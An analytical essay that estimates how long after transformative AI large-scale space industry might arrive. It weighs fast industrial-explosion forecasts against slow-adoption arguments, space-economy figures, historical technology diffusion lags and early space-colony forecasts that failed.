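# The case that large-scale space industry will come decades or centuries after advanced AI

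## What is being estimated, and how large space industry is now

Space industry, in the narrow sense, means extracting materials, making goods, generating power or running computers off Earth. Very little of it exists. Satellites have been a large business for decades, but they carry signals and pictures for customers on the ground, and nobody yet sells metal from an asteroid or ships factory goods from orbit in quantity. Some researchers who study advanced AI expect automated mines and factories to spread beyond Earth within years once machines can do most human work, including research. Others expect this to take decades or even centuries, because they doubt that a shortage of intelligence is what has held space industry back.

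The two camps disagree about the lag between transformative AI and large-scale space industry. Transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work people do, including research, cheaply enough to be widely used. Large-scale space industry means extraction, manufacturing, energy or computing beyond Earth on a scale that matters to the world economy, for example 1% of world output. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can still agree about the lag.

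### Why the answer depends on the milestone

The delay is counted from the arrival of advanced AI, and that date depends on how advanced AI is defined. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, points out in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if powerful AI is forecast to be only a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the predicted wait. She separates three thresholds. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. She applies these thresholds both to AI research and to AI production, which covers the whole supply chain needed to run a model, including mines, power plants and chip factories.

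The choice of starting point makes a large difference to the lag. If the lag is measured from parity in AI research, it includes all the years spent building robots and factories. Most of those years are already over by the time AI reaches supremacy in AI production, since by Cotra's account people would by then only hinder work like mining ore or sending something to space. Transformative AI as defined above falls somewhere between these milestones, because it has to be able to do the work, but nobody needs to have built the robots yet.

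The end point is worse. Consider three candidates:

- **A first profitable lunar mine.** This could be a single machine selling water to a single customer for some millions of dollars a year. With enough subsidy it might open before transformative AI arrives, and the lag would then be negative.
- **One per cent of world output.** The world produces goods and services worth roughly $115 trillion a year, so this mark stands at about $1.15 trillion today. It also moves. If AI makes the economy on Earth ten times larger, space industry has to be ten times larger to reach it.
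- **A swarm of collectors around the Sun**, often called a Dyson swarm. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of what arrives, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. A swarm that caught even a thousandth of the Sun's output would therefore supply some twenty billion times the energy people use now.

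Growing by a factor of twenty billion takes a little over 34 doublings, which is about 34 years if industry doubles every year and less than three if it doubles every month. So two people who share every assumption about AI can still give answers a generation apart, because one is estimating when there will be a mine and the other when there will be a swarm.

### The space economy today

Headline figures for the space economy make the 1% mark look closer than it is. The Space Foundation, a US non-profit that tracks the sector, put the 2024 total at $613 billion (*The Space Report 2025 Q2 Highlights Record $613 Billion Global Space Economy*, 2025). In *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), the economists Terzi and Nicoli compare a 2024 total of over $600 billion with Sweden's gross domestic product (GDP). That comparison somewhat overstates the size of the space economy, because the space total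 adds up revenues and budgets, while GDP counts only value added (sales minus what firms buy from other firms).

The Space Foundation estimates the global space economy at $686 billion in 2025, up 12% from the year before. Its report *The State of the Global Space Economy* (2026) breaks down the total in enough detail to show what the money pays for.

| Part of the space economy, 2025 | $ billion |
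|---|---|
| Navigation and timing services | 279.9 |
| Government space budgets | about 141 |
| Ground stations and user equipment | 139.8 |
| Satellite television and radio | 72.8 |
| Satellite communications | 28.4 |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 10.4 |
| Commercial launch | 6.2 |
| Earth observation | 4.3 |
| Insurance | 0.69 |
| Commercial human spaceflight | 0.65 |
| Lunar activities | 0.36 |
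| In-space servicing, assembly and manufacturing | 0.30 |
| Tracking of objects in orbit | 0.20 |

The largest line consists of mapping apps, fleet management, location-based advertising and similar services, nearly all of which use free signals from government satellites. Most of the equipment line is sales of devices that contain a navigation receiver, mainly phones and watches. These industries depend on space but operate on Earth.

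Other institutions define the space economy differently and get different totals. The OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026) gives $550–600 billion for 2025, "depending on scope". The Satellite Industry Association, a trade body, counts $429 billion for the same year, including $303 billion from commercial satellite business, according to *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (The Journal of Space Commerce, 2026). The most likely source of the gap is how much smartphone revenue each body counts as space revenue. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) values the downstream market alone, meaning services and products that use satellites, at about €490 billion, 77% of it from satellite navigation.

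The most reliable figures come from national accounts, but few countries have compiled these for space. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) put the gross output of the American space economy at $240.9 billion in 2023. The OECD put value added at $142.5 billion, or 0.5% of US GDP; in Italy the share was 0.14%. Satellite services are said to "support" a much larger share of British GDP, around 18%, but this figure measures how much of the economy would suffer if the satellites failed, not what the space sector produces.

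On a generous reading, two of the smallest lines in the $686 billion total count as space industry in the narrow sense. The first is in-space servicing, assembly and manufacturing, which earned $304 million. Its most mature business is docking with ageing communications satellites to keep them in service longer. The second is the lunar line, $364 million, which is the sum of the revenues of three companies, one of which, Firefly Aerospace, also sells rocket launches. Their lunar business depends heavily on government customers, and the Space Foundation lists resource extraction last among the activities that companies plan for the Moon, saying only that it will come "eventually". Computing in orbit may grow sooner, since SpaceX has filed plans for a constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites, but the first deployments are not due until 2027.

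Together the two lines come to $668 million, about 0.1% of the space economy. To reach $1.15 trillion, they would have to grow about 1,700-fold, or nearly eleven doublings. In-space servicing grew by 43% in 2025. If both lines grew at that rate and the rest of the world economy did not grow, they would get there in about 21 years. One year's growth from so small a base is a poor guide to the next twenty, so this estimate mainly shows how far the two lines are from $1.15 trillion. The headline total would pass $1 trillion in about four years at its recent growth rate of 9.8% a year, mostly because of navigation in phones and cars. That growth would not be evidence against the slow view, because it requires no factories in space.

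### The fast view

The most worked-out account of rapid physical growth after advanced AI comes from Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note. An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to begin later than the explosion in AI capabilities and to run more slowly at first. Data about physical tasks is expensive to collect, a factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train, and a perfect robot, unlike a perfect program, cannot run as a million copies the next day. They divide what follows into three stages:

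1. **AI-directed human labour.** Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them what to do and reorganises the firms around them. Better workers (about 2x), better-run firms (about 3x) and an influx of former office staff (about 2x) raise physical output roughly tenfold.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Machines replace the workers and make more machines. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. With abundant AI labour and present physical technology, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively put the first doublings at around a year.
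3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things at very high speed, and doubling times fall to days or weeks. The evidence here is biological: fruit fly populations can double in days.

The speed-up between the later stages rests on the experience curve, the fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative output. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the record of other industries that robot numbers will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings, the total time approaches *n*(1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 2*n* years. Growth would then hit its physical speed limit within two to ten years of the first robot factories. This result depends on the starting figure of one year and on nothing else slowing growth. Davidson and Hadshar leave resource limits out of the simple version, arguing that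 such limits have never capped economic growth before.

Their note is about industry in general and gives no date for space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly discusses industry beyond Earth. It argues that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids, moons and other planets, so with continued growth off-world industry "could dwarf that on Earth". The paper warns of a race for those resources. The first country or company to reach them could, without fighting anyone, turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance, much as Russia grew fifty-fold in territory between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons. The paper therefore calls for rules on off-world property before the race begins.

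Some of the same paper's figures favor a later move to space, though. Sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times present energy use, and humanity has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and silicon. Industry could therefore double more than six times before a lack of energy forced it off Earth. That would take less than seven years if each doubling took a year, a delay that hardly matters, but more than sixty years if each took a decade.

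Cotra's forecast is the fastest. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would, "a year or two into this process", likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology. In a January 2026 post, Cotra gives better-than-even odds that within ten years there will be a "self-sufficient" AI population, one with enough robots, mines and chip factories to keep growing if every human died. She expects such a population to grow until it nears hard physical limits, which she thinks would involve colonising space. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

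Even if Cotra is right about the invention of a spacecraft, building an industry that uses it would take some additional time. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has a more basic objection. It finds the first half of her argument, that automated research would make AI wildly better very quickly, quite plausible. But it says almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies are to build, with explicit assumptions about the AI doing the building. The one public example it could name is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which robots could double in weeks.

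### What the slow view rests on, and what kind of evidence there is

People who expect large-scale space industry to come decades or centuries after advanced AI can still accept that AI research will speed up enormously. The dispute is about how long space industry would take to follow, and four reasons for a long lag come up repeatedly.

The first is adoption. Diffusion, the process by which firms, households and governments take up new technology, is slow even when the technology works. The second is capital, because mines and power plants in space need very large sums years before they earn anything. The OECD estimates that private investment in space was only $11–13 billion in 2025. The third is regulation. Projects need licences and safety reviews, property rights are unsettled, and the number of countries with space regulations has risen by half in a decade. Finally, equipment for vacuum,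 dust and radiation needs physical testing, and cleverer engineers can't shorten a test that has to run for two years. Any of these could be a bottleneck, a slow or scarce input that limits the whole process however much the others grow.

Very few people have estimated the lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry, so most of the numbers in this debate are estimates of something related. Cotra, and Davidson and Hadshar, assume that very capable AI has arrived and forecast what happens next. Terzi and Nicoli instead extend the growth in launched payload since 2010, without accounting for AI, and project that the cost of reaching orbit will fall from $3,868 per kilogram in 2025 to about $300 in 2040. Their projection describes a world without transformative AI, so it is relevant to the lag only to the extent that AI would leave rockets, budgets and customers much as they are, which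 the fast camp denies.

Other estimates assume advanced AI but concern industry on Earth. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the arrival of self-sufficient AI at a median of 50 years from now, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never comes. He gives the slow view's reasons, that factories and regulatory approval take time and that robots break down. Cotra recalls him saying that he would not be surprised if the necessary cognitive abilities existed within ten years. Together, these statements suggest a gap of roughly forty years between capable AI and an industrial base on Earth that runs without people. That gap is an inference, and Lee was not asked about space. Space industry also would not have to be self-sufficient in his sense, since a lunar mine could still rely on a few hundred human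 technicians.

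## The argument that advanced AI spreads slowly, applied to space

The fullest case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They also expect people to stay in control of AI. They accept that models will keep improving, but argue that a better model changes the economy only after a long series of further steps, most of which take place outside AI laboratories.

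### From a better model to a changed economy

The essay separates invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption, and argues that each has its own timescale. Narayanan and Kapoor later split adoption into learning to use a tool and rebuilding an organisation around it, because the first is much quicker. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage and the limits on its speed.

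| Stage | Example from software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Unreliable results; the "last mile" of fitting a model to a use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

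Adaptation is the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that it takes decades and has not really started even among programmers, who took up AI early. He compared it to the electrification of factories, which brought gains only after owners rearranged the buildings and the work around electric power, a change that took about 40 years. A faster tool isn't enough in software either. He estimated that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

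Reliability is a separate obstacle. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks, might score 70% on a test because it always succeeds at 70% of the tasks. A firm could then hand those tasks over. But if it scores 70% because it fails at random three times in ten on every task, the firm can hand over very little. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

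Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly in safety-critical uses. For now, Narayanan says, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, running without supervision, and doing high-stakes work. Medicine is the standard example of slow adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all give doctors reasons to be careful.

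The last part of the argument is that some knowledge can't be learned from text. According to Narayanan's slides, AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, explains that, on this view, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It adds that a system may be able to avoid some of this wait if becoming extremely good at tasks such as coding gives it general skills, because it would then need much less feedback in a new field.

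Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position as models have improved. In November 2026 they and a colleague announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the transformation of society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. But they criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it could be widened. Clinical trials, for example, may well delay new drugs for years, so they ask whether simulation or better regulation could make trials faster. They see a bottleneck as often something people can widen if they want to. Anyone who uses their work to predict a long delay in space industry therefore has to explain why nobody would widen the bottlenecks there.

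Their timescale is also shorter than that of some sceptics of space industry. Narayanan speaks of "a couple of decades" for AI to reorganise work. The original essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. It says of the period after that, "We do not know," so it does not support a lag of centuries.

Even the couple of decades may not all count toward the lag between advanced AI and large-scale space industry. Narayanan thinks present models could transform the economy once firms and governments have removed the obstacles to using them, so in one sense he agrees with people who say that artificial general intelligence has arrived. Those decades of adoption are part of the lag if it starts when AI *can* do most work, but not if it starts when AI *does* most work, because adoption on Earth has already happened by then.

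### Four premises for extending the argument to space

Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI on Earth. *At a glance*, their list of their main essays, includes pieces on software, law, elections and liver transplants, and none of the titles is about space. Extending their argument to space industry is an inference that needs at least four premises they have not defended.

**Failures in space are hard to fix.** A mechanic can repair a mining robot that jams in Nevada, but one that jams on the Moon stays jammed unless another machine can free it. If a machine must complete 1,000 steps in a row without help and succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it will complete them all about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99%, it will do so about nine times in ten. A lunar mine would also need all three properties that Narayanan thinks agents cannot yet combine, because it would face surprises, be very expensive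 to lose and have few or no people on site.

The rules that slow AI in medicine exist to protect patients, but a failure at a robotic mine in space would cost the owner money without endangering anyone. An owner who could afford to lose nine machines out of ten could therefore launch them years before a hospital would accept comparable AI. The argument for slow adoption in space is strong while machines and launches are expensive, and it weakens as they get cheaper.

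**Customers are few.** Fitting a general AI system to a particular job costs money up front. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which draws on a study of the costs of computer vision, argues that firms will pay for this only if they can spread the cost over enough uses. If adapting a system to run a mine cost $200 million, 10,000 mines on Earth could share the bill at $20,000 each, but four mines on the Moon would owe $50 million each. (The figures are only illustrations.)

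This premise describes 2026 better than it describes the world after transformative AI. Much of the cost of adapting software is skilled labour, which transformative AI would make cheap. Lunar water or metal might still lack buyers. That is a real problem, but it would exist even if AI spread instantly.

**There is little operating data.** Nobody has run a commercial mine or factory on another world, so there are hardly any records of how drills and bearings wear after years in lunar dust. One machine yields only one machine-year of experience per year, however capable the AI that studies it. A hundred machines would yield it a hundred times faster, but somebody would have to pay for them before anyone knew whether they worked. Simulation and skills from mining on Earth can replace some of this experience, but it is hard to say in advance how much, because the important surprises are the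 ones missing from the simulation. Advanced AI weakens this premise less than the other three.

**Space industry depends on slow industries on the ground.** Rockets need engines, alloys, chips, propellant and launch sites, and many of the firms and agencies that supply them will be slow to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. Rockets climb through the airspace it manages. But a company that makes its own engines, rockets and satellites, as SpaceX does, needs fewer outside organisations to change. It can also pay slow suppliers to work faster, or replace them.

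A few slow steps can cancel most of the benefit of speed elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, make this point about AI research with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a hypothetical space project takes ten years, with six spent on design, software and paperwork and four on construction, flight and trials that AI cannot shorten, so *p* is 0.6. If AI does the six years of office work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over four years, which is about 2.5 times faster overall.

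Four-year projects add up to decades only if they have to follow one another, each using what people learned or earned from the last. In-space servicing and lunar business together would have to grow about 1,700-fold to reach 1% of today's world output. That would take about 43 years if each four-year generation of projects doubled the industry, or about 13 years if each made it ten times larger. Both estimates assume that AI can't speed up the physical work at all. They differ because of how much investors are willing to build in each round, and the theory of slow adoption is of little help in predicting that.

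### Capability and adoption in 2026

2026 was a good test of the theory because AI became much more capable quickly. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Claude also wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's October 2026 securities filing.

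Ordinary workplaces changed much less. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share was flat. The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of firms, and its results can be compared over a full year. The figures below come from *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

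| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |

Daily use of AI seems unlikely to take many decades to reach half of all employees, whichever way one extends the trend. It rose by six percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would reach half in a little under six years. If the share instead kept growing by 60% a year, it would pass half in about two and a half years.

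Daily use is still early adoption in Narayanan's scheme, however, and the surveys show much less evidence of adaptation. In May 2026, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) finds the benefits more in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this pattern a few years into the spread of a general-purpose technology.

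These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about space, the first being that they are averages. Daily use was 44% in the technology sector and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven other industries. An economy-wide productivity gain requires the slower industries to catch up, whereas a lunar factory depends only on the few firms that would build it. Those firms probably resemble Anthropic more than they resemble the average employer.

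The other weakness is that present tools mostly depend on employees choosing to use them. The speed at which employees adopt these tools may be a poor guide to how quickly a system would spread if it could do an employee's whole job, or replace the firm.

### When AI does its own adopting

If AI systems can manage a company, design its products and control the robots that make them, office workers don't have to learn new tools and managers don't have to redesign departments. Old factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity partly because their buildings and working habits suited steam. A new company could organise itself around AI from its first day, and space industry would consist almost entirely of new companies and new plant, with no large workforce to retrain.

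Most discussion of diffusion is about thousands of firms and millions of people, but one determined company or government could build a space industry worth 1% of world output while everyone else carried on as before. SpaceX did not have to wait for the average business to adopt AI before filing its plans for data-centre satellites. This objection is a serious problem for the inference from slow diffusion on Earth to slow growth in space, because it holds even if nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about ordinary firms is true.

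Some critics think Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded much of this. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives leaving most or all of the big decisions to AI. If they did, human managers might set the pace in name only. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, has also replied to the essay. His disagreement rests on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that a system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design.

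Forecasters disagree about when AI might reach this level. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives more than 50%. Although neither man is forecasting space industry, even Erdil, the more cautious of the two, has a median date of 2040 for full automation and expects the supply of human adopters to stop mattering by about then.

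The most direct reply from defenders of the slow view is that AI systems need permission. They cannot currently own land or hold a launch licence in their own names, and when something goes wrong, a court will look for a person or company to hold liable. Narayanan wants policymakers to prevent a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people, which he calls "already dystopian" whether or not the AI shares human values.

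That is a view about what people should do, and it predicts what will happen only if they do it. A company whose human directors approve whatever the AI proposes could satisfy much of the law while moving almost as fast as the AI alone. Liability would make those directors more careful, particularly about rockets that might fall on somebody, but it would matter much less for a robot that might break down on an empty plain. A government that wants a space industry can also issue its own licences and accept the liability. Narayanan rejects the idea that the first country to reach some level of AI will collect the economic rewards, since those depend on adoption throughout the economy. This seems right about national prosperity but is less convincing about a single large project that a government has decided to pay for.

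A better reply is that however capable an AI is, it needs sites, electricity, metal and launches, and people own nearly all of these. An AI without rich backers would have to earn money or persuade someone to provide it, and either could take years. But owners can move quickly when they expect a return. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, more than ten times the OECD's estimate of private investment in space in 2025. Human control of capital is therefore a reason to expect delay only while space looks like a poor investment.

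Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become capable enough to make the objection work. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, and the hard part of developing a new medical treatment is often a trial that lasts 10 to 15 years. They also have evidence from an experiment in which their team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results, and both agents had stopped with more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent.

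Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both problems, and also that they were already known for their position in the debate. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of human science, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later makes that hard to maintain, though it fits his other claim, that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Space engineering is an intermediate case, because it is usually easy to tell whether a drill works, but only after someone has built it and sent it to the right place.

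The doubts about physical limits therefore hold up better than the doubts about intelligence. A two-year trial would take a superintelligence two years as well, unless it found a way to do without the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives, and that in that case they would probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. Neither side would therefore have much reason to believe an estimate of the lag that splits the difference between a couple of decades of adaptation and a couple of years of AI-run expansion.

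The replies are fairly strong against an AI acting without human backers, since it would lack money, land and legal standing. They are much weaker against a company or government that wants the industry and lets AI run it, because slow adoption elsewhere would delay such a project by years rather than generations. Slow adoption alone would produce a lag of centuries only if every company and government able to try held back or failed for all of that time.

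## How long earlier technologies took, and how earlier forecasts of space industry fared

Economists have measured how long earlier technologies took to spread, and several famous predictions about space are now old enough to check. Nearly all of this evidence comes from a time when people did the work, so it is a good guide to how long space industry would take without transformative AI, but a much weaker guide to the timeline with it.

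### Two centuries of adoption lags

The standard study, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* by the economists Comin and Hobijn (2010), estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a particular country. National statistics often begin too late to record that first use, so Comin and Hobijn infer its date from the shape of the growth that followed.

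Their model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions, such as successive models of tractor. While a country uses only a few versions, each new one adds a lot to output, and later ones add less. Growth is therefore steep at first and then flattens. If a country's curve is still steep long after the invention, the country probably started late. In simplified form, the curve is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *v* − *D*),

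where *y* is the logarithm of the amount in use (tonnes of shipping, say, or kilowatt-hours), *t* is the year, *v* the year of invention and *D* the adoption lag. How intensively a country uses the technology affects *a*, which moves the whole curve up or down without bending it. This keeps the method from mistaking a country with few tractors for one that got its tractors late.

The average lag was 45 years. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft reported an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39, so few individual lags were close to the average. Differences between technologies explained more than half of the variation, and differences between countries about a fifth. The estimates were both plausible and precise for only 836 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology.

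Lags have also become shorter. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Over a century that adds up to 43 years, nearly the entire average lag of 45 years. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't continue forever, but it makes 45 years a poor forecast for anything invented in the 2030s.

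*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a newer study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the data to 31 technologies, including renewable energy and mobile networks. The average lag across them is 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
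| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues report that the time technologies take to spread fell from 50 years for inventions before 1950 to 15 years for those after 2000. The 15-year figure is puzzling, because the only post-2000 technologies in their data are 3G, which averages seven years, and 4G, which averages two. Whatever the correct figure is, most of the speed-up is in digital technology. Solar power took longer to spread than cars did, even though the solar cell was invented seventy years after the car.

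Space industry would probably spread slowly, as solar power did, rather than quickly, as 4G did. Operators could add 4G to networks they already ran, and customers were already paying for mobile service. Solar cells worked well enough to power a satellite in 1958, but their costs had to fall for decades before they could compete to supply a national grid.

The results also depend on the starting date, as the lag for space industry does. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but electric cars were on sale in the 1890s, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag.

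The average lags are too long for space industry because they cover many poor countries, whereas a space industry needs only one country or company to start it. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States began using powered merchant ships about 25 years after their invention, while half the countries in their sample took around a century. But a lag ends when use begins, which may be long before the technology matters to the economy. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies while falling further behind in how much they used them. A first lunar mine would count as adoption even if space industry remained a millionth of world output.

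More seriously, the data leave out technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Supersonic airliners, which carried passengers only from 1976 to 2003, are not among them. The average lag of 41 years therefore applies only to technologies that succeeded, and it does not show whether mining the Moon will ever succeed.

But for technologies that succeed, the data favour a lag of decades rather than centuries. In the newer study, no technology dating from after 1900 has an average lag above 56 years. Anyone who expects a lag of several centuries needs to explain why space industry would be far slower than anything in this record, or why it would fail for most of that time.

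### Why factories took 45 years to electrify

The history behind Narayanan's comparison between AI and electric power is well documented. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), an American manufacturer probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. In 1889, factories had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about a quarter of 1% of the power that drove their machines. Electricity overtook steam by about 1920 and supplied 78% of the power for factory machines by 1929.

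For much of that time, factories used electric motors much as they had used steam engines. A steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to each machine. Early adopters replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Next came "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Owners could do without shafts only when they adopted "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. They could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and shut down one department without stopping the rest.

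David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay in electrifying factories largely to cost. Factories built for steam or water power still worked, and scrapping them early did not pay. Electricity was also expensive until large central stations replaced small local ones, which required long transmission lines, heavy investment, and political changes that let power companies escape regulation by individual towns. Real electricity prices fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, when investment was high and wages had risen 50–70% relative to other prices over a decade, firms built new plants designed around electric motors. Growth in manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital rose to more than 5% a year, after three decades below 1%.

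Only part of this history applies to space. The Moon has no usable old factories that owners would want to keep running, so the cause that David and Wright stress most would be absent. The supply problems are more alike. A factory owner in 1900 could not build a regional grid alone, and the owner of a single lunar mine could not easily pay for landing pads, power plants and transport that would be worth building only for a group of customers.

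Devine's figures imply that the capacity of electric motors in American factories grew about 2,200-fold between 1889 and 1929, doubling just over eleven times, or about once every 3.6 years. In-space servicing and lunar business would need nearly eleven doublings to reach 1% of today's world output, which would take about 39 years at that rate. This is an analogy rather than a forecast, since the two quantities merely happen to need similar growth, and it ignores AI. But factory motors did grow from almost nothing to economic importance within four decades, and they were heavy equipment produced with human labour.

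### Space forecasts that failed

*The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill, 1974), by a Princeton physicist, set out the best-known plan for space industry. It gave 1988 as the earliest date for a rotating colony of 10,000 people at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit where objects tend to stay put. Larger colonies would follow in 1996, 2002 and 2008, the last with room for up to 20 million people, and from about 2014 each colony would be able to build another in six years. According to the paper, nearly all industry could leave Earth in less than a century.

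O'Neill planned to launch as little as possible from Earth. The first colony would weigh 500,000 tonnes, and an electromagnetic launcher would throw 98% of that into space from the Moon. He put the cost at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the $33 billion he gave for the Apollo Moon programme. The colonists would later cover their costs by building solar power satellites, huge collectors that beam energy to Earth. In *Space Colonies* (1976), O'Neill still thought a colony could be in orbit by 1990.

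Less favourable estimates soon followed. PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976), a review of satellite power, cited a cost of $100 billion, plus or minus $50 billion, for the first colony. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase over earlier estimates. One estimate in the review assumed a first colony in 2000. The review also included a calculation in which power sales would repay the programme with 10% interest in 24 years, so investors would have had to wait a long time for a return on machinery that had not yet been built.

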